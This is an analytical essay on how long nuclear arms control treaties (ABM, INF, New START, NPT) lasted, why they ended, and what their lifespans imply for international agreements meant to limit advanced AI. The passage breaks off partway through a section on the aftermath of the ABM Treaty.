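# How long arms control treaties last, and what that implies for managing AI risk indefinitely

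## What is an arms control regime, and why does its lifespan matter for AI?

Arms control is when states, often hostile ones, agree to limit weapons they could otherwise build. An arms control regime is such an agreement together with the inspections, organizations and habits that keep it working. The best-known regimes cover nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them. Most began as agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Russia replaced after 1991. Under some plans for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), governments would similarly agree on how capable AI systems may become, or how fast, and then check on one another. Whether that could keep people safe depends partly on how long such agreements last.

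The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, or ABM Treaty, illustrates the parts of a regime. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It limited missile defences, meaning interceptors built to destroy incoming warheads and the launchers and radars that go with them. Strong defences give a rival a reason to build more missiles to overcome them, and the two governments wrote in the preamble that limiting defences would help curb the race in offensive arms. Each side could have two sites with at most 100 interceptors apiece, which a 1974 protocol cut to one site. For verification, or checking each other's compliance, they relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and each promised not to interfere with the other's or hide things from them. A Standing Consultative Commission handled doubts about compliance, and the parties were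 to review the treaty together every five years.

Later treaties had more elaborate provisions. According to the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* archive, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. New START, the 2010 treaty on *Measures for the Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. For verification, it provided for a shared database, notices whenever the data changed, and inspections at missile, submarine and air bases.

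The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) places different obligations on nuclear-weapon states and on all other parties. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states agree not to pass the weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but keeps its right to civilian nuclear energy.

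| Treaty | What it limited | Parties | Stated duration | Notice to leave | Entered into force | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | US and Soviet Union, later Russia | Unlimited | 6 months | 3 October 1972 | 13 June 2002, after 29.7 years |
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range | US and Soviet Union, later Russia and other successor states | Unlimited | 6 months | 1 June 1988 | 2 August 2019, after 31.2 years |
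| New START | Long-range nuclear warheads, missiles and bombers | US and Russia | 10 years, extendable by up to 5 | 3 months | 5 February 2011 | 5 February 2026, after 15 years |
| NPT | Spread of nuclear weapons to more states | Nearly all states | 25 years, then indefinite from 1995 | 3 months | 5 March 1970 | Still in force after more than 56 years |

### How a treaty starts and stops binding

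After signing an arms control treaty, governments usually have to ratify it before it takes effect, which means confirming under their own constitutional rules that they accept it. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The ABM Treaty and New START each became binding on the day the two governments exchanged their instruments of ratification. That took a little over four months for the ABM Treaty and ten months for New START, by the dates in the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) profile *New START Treaty*. A treaty open to every country instead sets a threshold of ratifications. The NPT required ratification by forty signatories in addition to Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, which kept its official copies. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force twenty months later, on 5 March 1970, according to the fact sheet *Treaty on the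 Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011).

A treaty can stop binding through expiry, withdrawal, suspension or replacement. Expiry requires no decision. New START had a ten-year term and could be extended by at most five years. The United States and Russia agreed to the full five in February 2021, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records. Keeping its limits legally binding after that would have required an amendment or a new treaty.

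A party can withdraw from a treaty on its own, and if the treaty has only two parties, its withdrawal frees both. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The INF Treaty ended in the same way. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty stopped being binding exactly six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. When one party leaves a treaty with many members, the others remain bound.

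Suspension is harder to classify, because a party stops carrying out some or all of its duties while the treaty formally stays in force. Russia announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending New START, so for almost three of the treaty's fifteen years in force, one of its two parties had stopped implementing it. Measuring a regime's life from its legal dates alone will therefore sometimes overstate how long it worked.

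Replacement can have the opposite effect, making arms control look shorter-lived than it was. When New START entered into force, it replaced a treaty on strategic offensive reductions that the same two countries had signed in May 2002, and the older treaty ended that day. A simple count of terminated treaties would show it ending within nine years of its signature. But the two countries had gone straight from one set of limits to another, so it would be odd to call that a failure.

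### What "unlimited duration" means

The ABM and INF treaties were both "of unlimited duration". In law, the phrase means that the parties have set no end date, but it does not oblige them to stay. The first paragraph of Article XV of the ABM Treaty made the treaty unlimited in duration. The second, a supreme-interests clause, gave each party the right to withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests". *International Agreements of Unlimited Duration* (Christol, 2002) discussed the two provisions together after the United States had invoked the second. NTI describes the same two provisions in the INF Treaty.

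The phrase "if it decides" makes the departing state the judge of its own case. The state has to name the extraordinary events in its notice, but no court or commission rules on whether they were extraordinary or whether supreme interests were at stake. The main restraints on a government are the delay before withdrawal takes effect, which gives the other states time to object, bargain or prepare, and the embarrassment of giving weak reasons in public.

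The withdrawal clause is older than these treaties. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the NPT's version to Article IV of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the 1963 agreement that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The NPT's drafters added that a withdrawing state must also notify the United Nations Security Council and state its reasons. A withdrawal from the NPT therefore goes before a body that can impose sanctions, while the withdrawal clauses of the ABM Treaty and New START involve no such body.

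New START also had a supreme-interests clause, although it was due to expire anyway. When the NPT's members decided on 11 May 1995 to extend their treaty indefinitely, they left its exit clause unchanged. The stated durations in the table therefore range from ten years to forever, but at any given time a party to one of these treaties could rely on the other side being legally bound for only another three to six months.

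If a treaty has no exit clause, the default rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement about how treaties work. The United States has never ratified it, but the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which dates from before the Convention took effect, already describes it as generally recognised as "the authoritative guide to current treaty law and practice". The official British text, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1980), groups the rules on ending a treaty in a single section, and three articles in that section matter most here.

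- **Article 54** lets a state leave in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- **Article 56** covers a treaty that has no provision on ending or leaving it. The presumption is that nobody may leave, unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state that does have the right must give twelve months' notice.
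- **Article 62** deals with changed circumstances, and it is narrow on purpose. The change must be fundamental and unforeseen. It must affect something that was an essential basis of the parties' consent, and it must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. A state cannot plead a change that its own breach of the treaty brought about.

Under Article 55, in the same section, a treaty with many members does not end just because its membership falls below the number needed for entry into force. The NPT could therefore legally survive many withdrawals, whereas any of the other three treaties could end by one government's decision.

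These defaults are stricter than the supreme-interests clause. A government relying on Article 62 would have to meet a demanding legal test, while one relying on the clause only has to decide for itself that the clause's test is met. The drafters of an AI treaty could therefore make it harder to leave, on paper, by omitting the clause. Fewer states might then join, since they have reason not to permanently give up their freedom over a technology their security may come to depend on. Omitting the clause also would not stop a government that was prepared to break the law.

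### Managing a risk and ending it

Plans for advanced AI require different things from a regime. Some aim to end the risk, which here means reaching a condition in which safety no longer depends on keeping any regime in force. For instance, researchers might find reliable ways to make AI systems do what people intend. That would end the risk only if everyone able to build a dangerous system used those methods, or if the rest of the world could defend itself against those who did not. Such a plan may still include a treaty as a bridging regime, a temporary limit that has to hold until that condition is met.

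Other plans rely on permanent risk management, with rules and monitoring that must keep the danger within limits for as long as the technology exists. One example would be an international cap on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems, if the cap were never expected to become unnecessary. The regime behind such a plan must never fail, or at least must never lapse for long enough that someone could build what it was meant to prevent.

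That requirement is severe. A regime's hazard rate is the chance per year that it ends, given that it is still in force. If the rate were a steady 2 per cent, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the regime would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty years (0.98^50) and a 13 per cent chance of lasting a hundred. A 90 per cent chance of lasting a century would require a hazard rate of about 0.1 per cent. At any steady rate above zero, the regime will eventually end. Only a regime whose hazard rate kept falling could last indefinitely, and some institutions may become sturdier with age.

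The choice between these kinds of plan became practical in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, so that society would have "the option to buy time". In November, Dario Amodei, a signatory and the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law for the most advanced AI developers. He listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

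Neither document is a draft treaty, and Amodei's proposals contain elements of both kinds of plan. In September he argued for slowing down as a bridge. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "an extra year or two" spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. All four treaties in the table lasted far longer than that. But he took the idea of resident evaluators from banking, where supervision has no expected end, and he wrote in November that the risks of AI can become very small but never precisely zero, which means that somebody has to go on managing them.

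There is also some doubt about how much time his measures would gain. The proposed speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research would continue during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The result depends on one forecasting model, but if it is roughly right, a delay of a year or two would need stronger limits. Those would be more burdensome, and rivals abroad would have to accept them too. Amodei's September plan includes coordination with China as its third step, at which point AI policy begins to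 resemble arms control.

States have negotiated limits on strategic weapons many times, and the limits have lasted for decades at best, including those declared to be unlimited in duration. Limits on AI would be agreements of the same general kind, among some of the same states. Nobody should therefore count on AI limits being permanent, and a plan that depends on them to stay safe is inadequate. This conclusion is weaker than a prediction that any particular AI treaty will fail, but it could still be wrong. It rests on only four treaties, three of which depended on relations between the same two powers. The NPT, the oldest of the four, is still in force, so its 56 years are only a minimum for its lifespan. AI may also differ from missiles in ways that make limits easier to keep, or much harder.

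## Why did the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START end?

The United States left the ABM Treaty to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited. It left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of fielding a prohibited missile. New START expired, though by then Russia had stopped carrying out much of it. Each time, the two governments disagreed about what had gone wrong. Internal documents have since settled only one of the disputes, over a Soviet radar.

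### The ABM Treaty, 1972 to 2002

Each superpower deterred the other by keeping enough missiles to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A nationwide missile defence threatened that balance even if it could never stop a full-scale attack, because it might stop the few missiles a country had left after a first strike. A government that believed its defence could stop them would have less to fear from striking first, and its rival, anticipating this, would build more missiles.

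American officials proposed limits on defences in 1967, and Soviet officials answered that the talks should cover offensive arms as well. Later the Soviet Union wanted to negotiate about defences alone, while the United States insisted on at least a start on limiting offensive weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*. The two sides settled on two agreements, the ABM Treaty and a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles, and signed both on the same day.

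Besides capping interceptors, the ABM Treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It also restricted the large radars that a missile defence needs to track warheads and guide interceptors. These take years to build, so a government planning a nationwide defence would have to start with them. Both countries also needed large radars to warn them of an attack, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars, but only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, where they would be less useful for defending the interior. Satellites could easily check this rule because a radar thirty storeys high is too big to hide.

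Neither country made much use of the missile defences the ABM Treaty still allowed. The United States built its site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but soon closed it because it was not worth the cost. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and Russia still operated it in 2023 (Congressional Research Service, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, 2023).

#### The Krasnoyarsk radar

By the summer of 1983, American officials were complaining about a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood far inside the country and faced across Soviet territory. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) called the radar a significant violation of a central element of the treaty. It added that the radar and other Soviet activities together suggested that the Soviet Union might be preparing a defence of its whole territory.

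Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. They also objected that the United States had put a large new radar into service at Thule in Greenland and was building another at Fylingdales in Britain, both outside American territory. This counter-charge appears in a leadership paper of November 1987, the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. American officials answered that they were modernising existing radars at both sites. The Soviet complaint was arguable, because the treaty restricted future deployments without making clear whether a much more capable replacement counted as one.

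The Soviet case for the Krasnoyarsk radar was much weaker, and Soviet officials knew it. In an internal note dated 24 December, Katayev (1986) conceded that the radar contradicted Article VI, because its antenna faced inland to cover missiles arriving from the north-east. This made it an early-warning radar in a location the treaty prohibited. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on a book by the former Soviet experts Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov to explain the choice of site. A permitted location such as Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and no construction infrastructure. Building near Krasnoyarsk was cheaper, and the defence minister and the General Staff had the decisive influence on the choice. The radar did violate the treaty, but if this account is right, the American fear of a hidden nationwide missile defence was mistaken.

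The 1987 paper also shows what Soviet leaders hoped to get in return for fixing the problem. They considered freezing work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States did the same in Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries gave up, for ten years, their right to leave the ABM Treaty. American officials refused to trade and insisted that the radar come down. In 1988 they said they could not conclude a new strategic arms agreement while it stood. They also warned that they might declare a material breach, which in treaty law can entitle the injured party to suspend or end a treaty.

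Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing strategic forces, and in September 1989 he promised President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar unconditionally. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who was one of the six signers of the 1987 paper, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been "an open violation of ABM", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The first evidence of dismantling appeared in May 1990, about seven years after the first American complaints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). Krasnoyarsk is the only disputed violation of these three treaties that the accused government admitted and then corrected.

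#### The return of missile defence

By then the United States also wanted to loosen the treaty's limits. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan had begun the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for defences, some of them based in space, against even a massive Soviet attack. His administration then put forward a "broad interpretation" of the treaty, under which the limits on development and testing would not fully apply to new kinds of technology. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, describes this as an attempt to justify the programme. American critics who studied the negotiating record concluded that the parties had meant the limits to cover future systems too. In 1985 the administration proposed replacing the treaty with one that allowed more extensive defences, but those talks failed.

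After the Cold War, American planners turned to smaller threats. Iraq's use of Scud missiles in 1991 raised interest in defences against shorter-range missiles. The ABM Treaty did not limit these defences, but it also did not specify how they differed from the defences it did limit. The United States and Russia agreed on a distinction in 1997, but President Bill Clinton never sent the agreement to the Senate because he expected to lose the vote. In August 1998 North Korea tested a three-stage missile, and the Clinton administration began to consider a national missile defence.

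In January 2000, Clinton's officials told their Russian counterparts that the planned missile defence system would violate the ABM Treaty, and proposed a protocol amending it to allow 100 interceptors in Alaska. Russian officials refused. They argued that the United States was exaggerating the threat from small states and could later expand the system until it threatened Russia's own missiles. The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers thought there was another reason. Russian officials may have believed, wrongly, that the United States would never withdraw from the treaty, and that refusing to amend it would therefore stop the defences.

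George W. Bush's administration mostly wanted to end the ABM Treaty. On 1 May 2001 Bush called for moving beyond it, and for much of that year his officials urged Russia to join the United States in setting it aside. Vladimir Putin refused to leave jointly but offered to consider changes that would allow more missile defense tests. By some accounts, Russia wanted the right to judge whether each proposed test complied, which the Bush administration would not accept. In July a Pentagon review group found that planned tests could violate the treaty, possibly within months. Officials promised to postpone or change any test that would violate it.

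Bush announced the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001. In its diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States listed the extraordinary events that it said justified leaving. States and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, some had shown they were willing to use them against Americans, and several states were developing long-range missiles. Bush also cited the attacks of 11 September and argued that the Soviet Union and the hostility that led to the treaty were both gone.

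Putin called the U.S. decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty a mistake. He found the reasons unconvincing, since neither terrorists nor "rogue states" had strategic missiles or were likely to get them. Boese reports in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* that Senator Joseph Biden doubted the threats met the supreme-interests test, though he admitted that winning the argument might have no practical effect. Biden and fellow senior Democrat Carl Levin pointed out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a long-range missile attack the least likely threat to the United States. They also argued that the treaty was not yet preventing any missile defense test the country needed.

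Bush had called for moving beyond the treaty four months before the September attacks, so they cannot have been the original reason for leaving. The Pentagon's own review makes it hard to accept the senators' claim that the treaty did not yet constrain testing. In any case, the treaty plainly prohibited the nationwide defence that Bush wanted to deploy. Both governments had been observing its limits, and Russia was willing to continue. The treaty ended because the United States' aims had changed and the two governments could not agree on an amendment to accommodate them.

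### The INF Treaty, 1988 to 2019

The INF Treaty grew out of worry within NATO about a new Soviet missile. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of 4,000 kilometres, which could reach most of NATO's European members but not the United States. Some Europeans feared that an American president would not retaliate on their behalf if that meant exposing American cities to attack, and the Congressional Research Service reports that people asked at the time whether the United States would "trade New York for Bonn".

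NATO responded in 1979 by deciding to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe, 108 ballistic and 464 cruise, while offering to negotiate limits on both sides. In 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up such missiles entirely. This "zero option" looked unattractive to the Soviet Union, whose missiles were already in place, and its negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983. Talks resumed in 1985, and in 1987 Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban that also covered shorter-range missiles.

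The ban covered ground-launched missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads, but not missiles on ships or aircraft. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Under the treaty, both countries could still aim their longer-range missiles at the same targets. The treaty was therefore useful militarily because it removed a class of weapons that could strike command centres, airfields and ports at short notice, and politically because it removed a source of distrust within NATO.

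The INF Treaty was the first US-Soviet treaty to let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Each side could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections at listed sites. The treaty allowed inspections only until ten years after the parties had finished destroying their missiles, so they stopped in May 2001. After that, the two countries relied on satellites and other intelligence, along with a Special Verification Commission where either could raise a complaint.

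Discontent with the INF Treaty started early in Moscow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that Soviet critics objected to including the SS-23, which they said had never flown as far as 500 kilometres. Military leaders thought Gorbachev had given away too much, especially the missiles in Asia aimed at China and American bases.

China was a problem for both parties because it had never joined the INF Treaty and was free to build the missiles they had given up. In 2007 Russia's former defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told the American defence secretary that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia proposed opening the treaty to every state with such missiles, and the United States supported the idea, but no other country joined. Putin also threatened to withdraw over American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic.

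#### The 9M729 missile

In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, which American officials later identified as the 9M729. They had seen tests as early as 2008, told Congress of their concerns in 2011 and raised the matter with Russia in 2013.

One reason for the delay was that the treaty let countries test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from fixed launchers on land, at any range. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* describes how Russia used this exception as cover. Russia first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Neither test looked like a violation by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile, ground-launched missile of forbidden range. Coats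 said that the programme started in the mid-2000s and that Russia had fielded several battalions by late 2018. According to press reports, deployment began in December 2016.

Russian officials first denied that any such missile existed. After the United States published its name in late 2017, they acknowledged the 9M729 but denied that it could fly far enough to break the treaty. They described it as an upgrade of a permitted missile for the Iskander launcher, and said it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017. In January 2019 they showed its canister to foreign military attachés and said the missile was slightly longer than the permitted one because it had a bigger warhead and a new guidance system.

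The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly until it ran out of fuel, so neither a short test flight nor a look at its canister could prove that a missile complied. The dispute depended on whether the missile that had flown a long way from a fixed launcher was the same one that Russia had put on mobile launchers. According to Coats, Russia never answered American questions about the fixed-launcher flights, although the United States had supplied details of them.

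Russia also accused the United States of three violations:

- **Target missiles.** To test its defences, the United States fired targets built from the engines of old ballistic missiles, and Russia argued that these amounted to forbidden missiles. American officials answered that one such target, the Hera, was a research booster and not a weapon.
- **Armed drones.** Russian officials argued that these met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. US Defense Department reviews found that the drones complied.
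- **The Mk-41 launcher.** American warships use it to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the United States installed a version on land in Romania for missile defence. Russia argued that the land version could fire Tomahawks too. American officials replied that it differed from the ship version, and the Arms Control Association noted that the Mk-41 had never fired a ground-launched cruise missile.

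Of these, the Mk-41 complaint had the most substance, because an outside observer could not easily tell what the launcher in Romania could fire. At a last meeting in Geneva in January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 if the United States showed that the Romanian launchers could not fire cruise missiles. American officials refused, saying an inspection could not establish the Russian missile's range, and demanded that Russia destroy the missile.

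On the public evidence, Russia probably violated the INF Treaty. Democratic and Republican administrations in the United States both reached that conclusion, and NATO called on Russia to return to compliance. But the United States has never published the flight data, so outsiders have to rely on officials' descriptions of it. It is doubtful whether a longer inspection period would have prevented the violation, because inspectors could visit only the sites listed in the treaty and had no right to look for a new missile elsewhere.

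#### The decision to leave

The Obama administration kept the United States in the INF Treaty, saying that it still served American interests, and tried to bring Russia back into compliance. In late 2017 the Trump administration adopted a policy of diplomacy, sanctions and research on an American intermediate-range missile. In October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. He said that the United States would have to develop such missiles itself.

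In December 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Russia did not, and on 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the treaty and gave notice that it would withdraw. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day. In March its Foreign Ministry was still refusing to destroy missiles that it said the United States had condemned "without any reason", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won’t Destroy Missiles U.S. Claims Break INF Treaty* (2019). The treaty ended in August.

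American officials argued that a treaty obeyed by only one side was worse than no treaty. Coats believed Russia had wanted to keep the United States constrained while quietly building missiles of its own. Russia said the United States had invented the violation as a pretext for leaving.

In Arms Control Wonk, Krepon offered an explanation that was less flattering to both governments, though he called it speculative. He guessed that the Russian General Staff had wanted to recover what Gorbachev gave up, and that Putin agreed. In his account, Trump's readiness to withdraw then let the two countries share the blame while both militaries regained weapons they had lost in 1987. This fits the public record in one important respect, since officials in both countries had complained about China's missiles. But American officials spent more than five years trying to end Russia's violation before they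 gave notice, and without the 9M729 they would have had a much weaker case for leaving.

### New START, 2011 to 2026

New START continued a series of limits on long-range weapons. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. It was meant partly to make a first strike less tempting. A missile with many warheads can destroy several enemy missiles on the ground, which gives each government a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its own. START expired in December 2009. A treaty signed in 2002 was still in force, but it had no verification provisions, and the two countries were already negotiating New START.

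New START capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, so that neither could keep a large reserve of empty launchers and fill them quickly. Each government could choose its own mix of forces within these limits. Both countries met them by the deadline of 5 February 2018.

New START dropped the 1991 START treaty's rule that every missile of a given type counted as carrying the same number of warheads, whatever was really on it. Instead, each side declared its actual total. This was more accurate, but it made inspections more important, because satellite images can show how many silos a country has but not easily how many warheads are on each missile. Each country could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. A Bilateral Consultative Commission was to meet at least twice a year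 to discuss problems.

The dispute over missile defence continued under New START. When Russia signed the treaty, it declared that it might withdraw if American defences grew enough to threaten its nuclear forces. American critics objected to what the treaty left out, especially Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's entire nuclear arsenal.

These objections nearly ended New START in 2021. Late in 2020 the Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia would freeze its total number of warheads, including shorter-range ones, for a year. Russian officials accepted a freeze in principle but refused the American demands for verifying it. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021 and agreed to a full five-year extension without new conditions. The extension took effect on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have expired.

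#### Inspections stop, then data

The United States and Russia had already halted New START inspections by mutual agreement because of COVID-19. In the second half of 2022 the United States tried to restart them, and Russia refused. On 21 February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended the treaty. Putin cited American support for Ukraine and other Western acts he considered hostile, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. Russia stopped sending data and notifications and stopped taking part in the treaty's commission, but promised to stay within the numerical limits.

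The United States called Russia's suspension of New START "irresponsible and unlawful". The treaty's article on duration, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), covers expiry, replacement and withdrawal, but not suspension. The United States had already found Russia in violation of the treaty for refusing inspections and commission meetings. It responded by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors from American bases.

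Russian officials refused to treat nuclear limits separately from other disputes. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained in 2023 that the United States wanted to discuss only the issues that interested it and ignored those that mattered to Russia. Russia's conditions for returning to New START were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that future talks include Britain and France. Neither condition concerned American conduct under the treaty. Russia was using the treaty as leverage in a wider conflict. The United States had once held up a new treaty over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but its demand concerned a breach of arms control.

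It is less certain whether Russia kept to the numerical limits. American officials reported finding no large-scale activity above them. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. This estimate rested on national technical means. Without inspections, neither country could confirm that the other was complying.

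#### Why there was no further extension

The 2021 extension used up all five years that Article XIV of New START allowed. The 1991 START treaty had allowed repeated five-year extensions.

The parties could have amended Article XIV, but Article XV required an amendment to go through the same steps as the treaty itself, which meant ratification in both countries. A new treaty would also have needed ratification. New START had taken ten months to go from signature to entry into force, when relations were much better. By the autumn of 2025, the two governments had less than five months left and were not negotiating.

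Putin's proposal of 22 September 2025 avoided this problem by making no legal claim. He offered to keep to the central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. This would have been a political promise that either government could drop at any time. The United States would have given up little by accepting, but the proposal did not include verification, so American officials would still have been unable to count Russian warheads.

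Trump first called Russia's offer a good idea. In January 2026, he said of New START to the *New York Times* that "if it expires, it expires" and that he would get a better agreement. In the same interview he said both that China should be part of a new agreement and that he would make a deal with Russia without China. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators of New START, told a Senate committee on 3 February that Russia could quickly add warheads to its missiles if the United States ignored the offer and began to expand its own forces. The next day, Russia's Foreign Ministry confirmed that it had received no formal reply (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Diplomats meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement, but neither president had approved one when the treaty expired on 5 February.

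Trump wrote that day that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". On 6 February the State Department's Thomas DiNanno argued that New START had left out Russia's shorter-range weapons, in which Russia had a large advantage, and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 600 warheads, almost three times as many as in 2020, and would have 1,000 by 2030. China refused to join talks while its forces remained so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

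The American complaints about scope were accurate, but they were equally true in 2021, when the United States agreed to extend the treaty. They better explain why it wanted a different treaty than why it let the limits expire before it had one. DiNanno also pointed out that the United States had warheads in reserve that the president could now choose to deploy. Some members of Congress and a bipartisan commission had been urging preparations for a larger force since 2023. The Federation of American Scientists puts more weight on years of failed diplomacy and on Russia's refusal to separate nuclear talks from the war in Ukraine. That seems to better explain why there was no successor, since Russia had shut down the treaty's own channels almost three years earlier.

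### When each treaty stopped working

Although a treaty stops binding on a definite day, when it stopped working is a matter of judgement, and the answer depends on whether one judges it by the weapons it limited or by the means of checking them.

| Treaty | Stopped working in practice | Ended in law | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | June 2002, though the Soviet Union was in breach over one radar for much of the 1980s | 13 June 2002 | None |
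| INF Treaty | December 2016 at the latest, if the American account is right; February 2019 by the Russian account | 2 August 2019 | At least 2 years 8 months, or 6 months |
| New START, verification | 2020 for inspections, February 2023 for data exchange | 5 February 2026 | Almost 6 years, or almost 3 |
| New START, numerical limits | Largely kept until expiry, with a possible small Russian excess in 2024 | 5 February 2026 | Little or none |

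The ABM Treaty is the simplest case. American officials were still changing their test plans to comply with it in 2001, and no one has shown that either country broke its main limits during the six-month notice period before the United States withdrew.

December 2016, when Russia reportedly deployed the 9M729 missile, is a cautious date for the INF Treaty's failure. The violation began earlier, because the treaty also banned producing and flight-testing such a missile. If the failure is dated to the first suspicious tests in 2008, the ban worked for about 20 of the 31 years it was legally in force. Nobody outside the Russian government could have known about the violation in 2008, and American analysts needed several years to be confident of it. A country relying on a treaty may therefore be unprotected for some time before it finds out.

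The United States knew at once that Russia had suspended New START, because Russia announced it publicly and stopped sending data. Both countries seem to have kept to the weapons limits for about three years after the treaty's checks stopped, partly because they had planned their forces around those limits. During that time, each relied on the other's word and its own satellites.

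## What happened after the limits lapsed?

The end of a treaty does harm only if governments then do what it had prevented. After the ABM Treaty ended, the United States built a small missile defence, and Russia spent two decades developing weapons to get past it. After the INF Treaty ended, both countries fielded missiles that it had banned. New START expired ten months ago, and neither country appears to have deployed extra warheads so far.

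### After the ABM Treaty

Russia first responded on 14 June 2002, one day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, by announcing that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have limited land-based missiles to one warhead each. START II had never entered into force, and the Russian parliament had made its approval conditional on the ABM Treaty surviving. Losing START II may have been the most lasting effect of the American withdrawal. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia's roughly 324 land-based missiles can carry up to 1,092 warheads.

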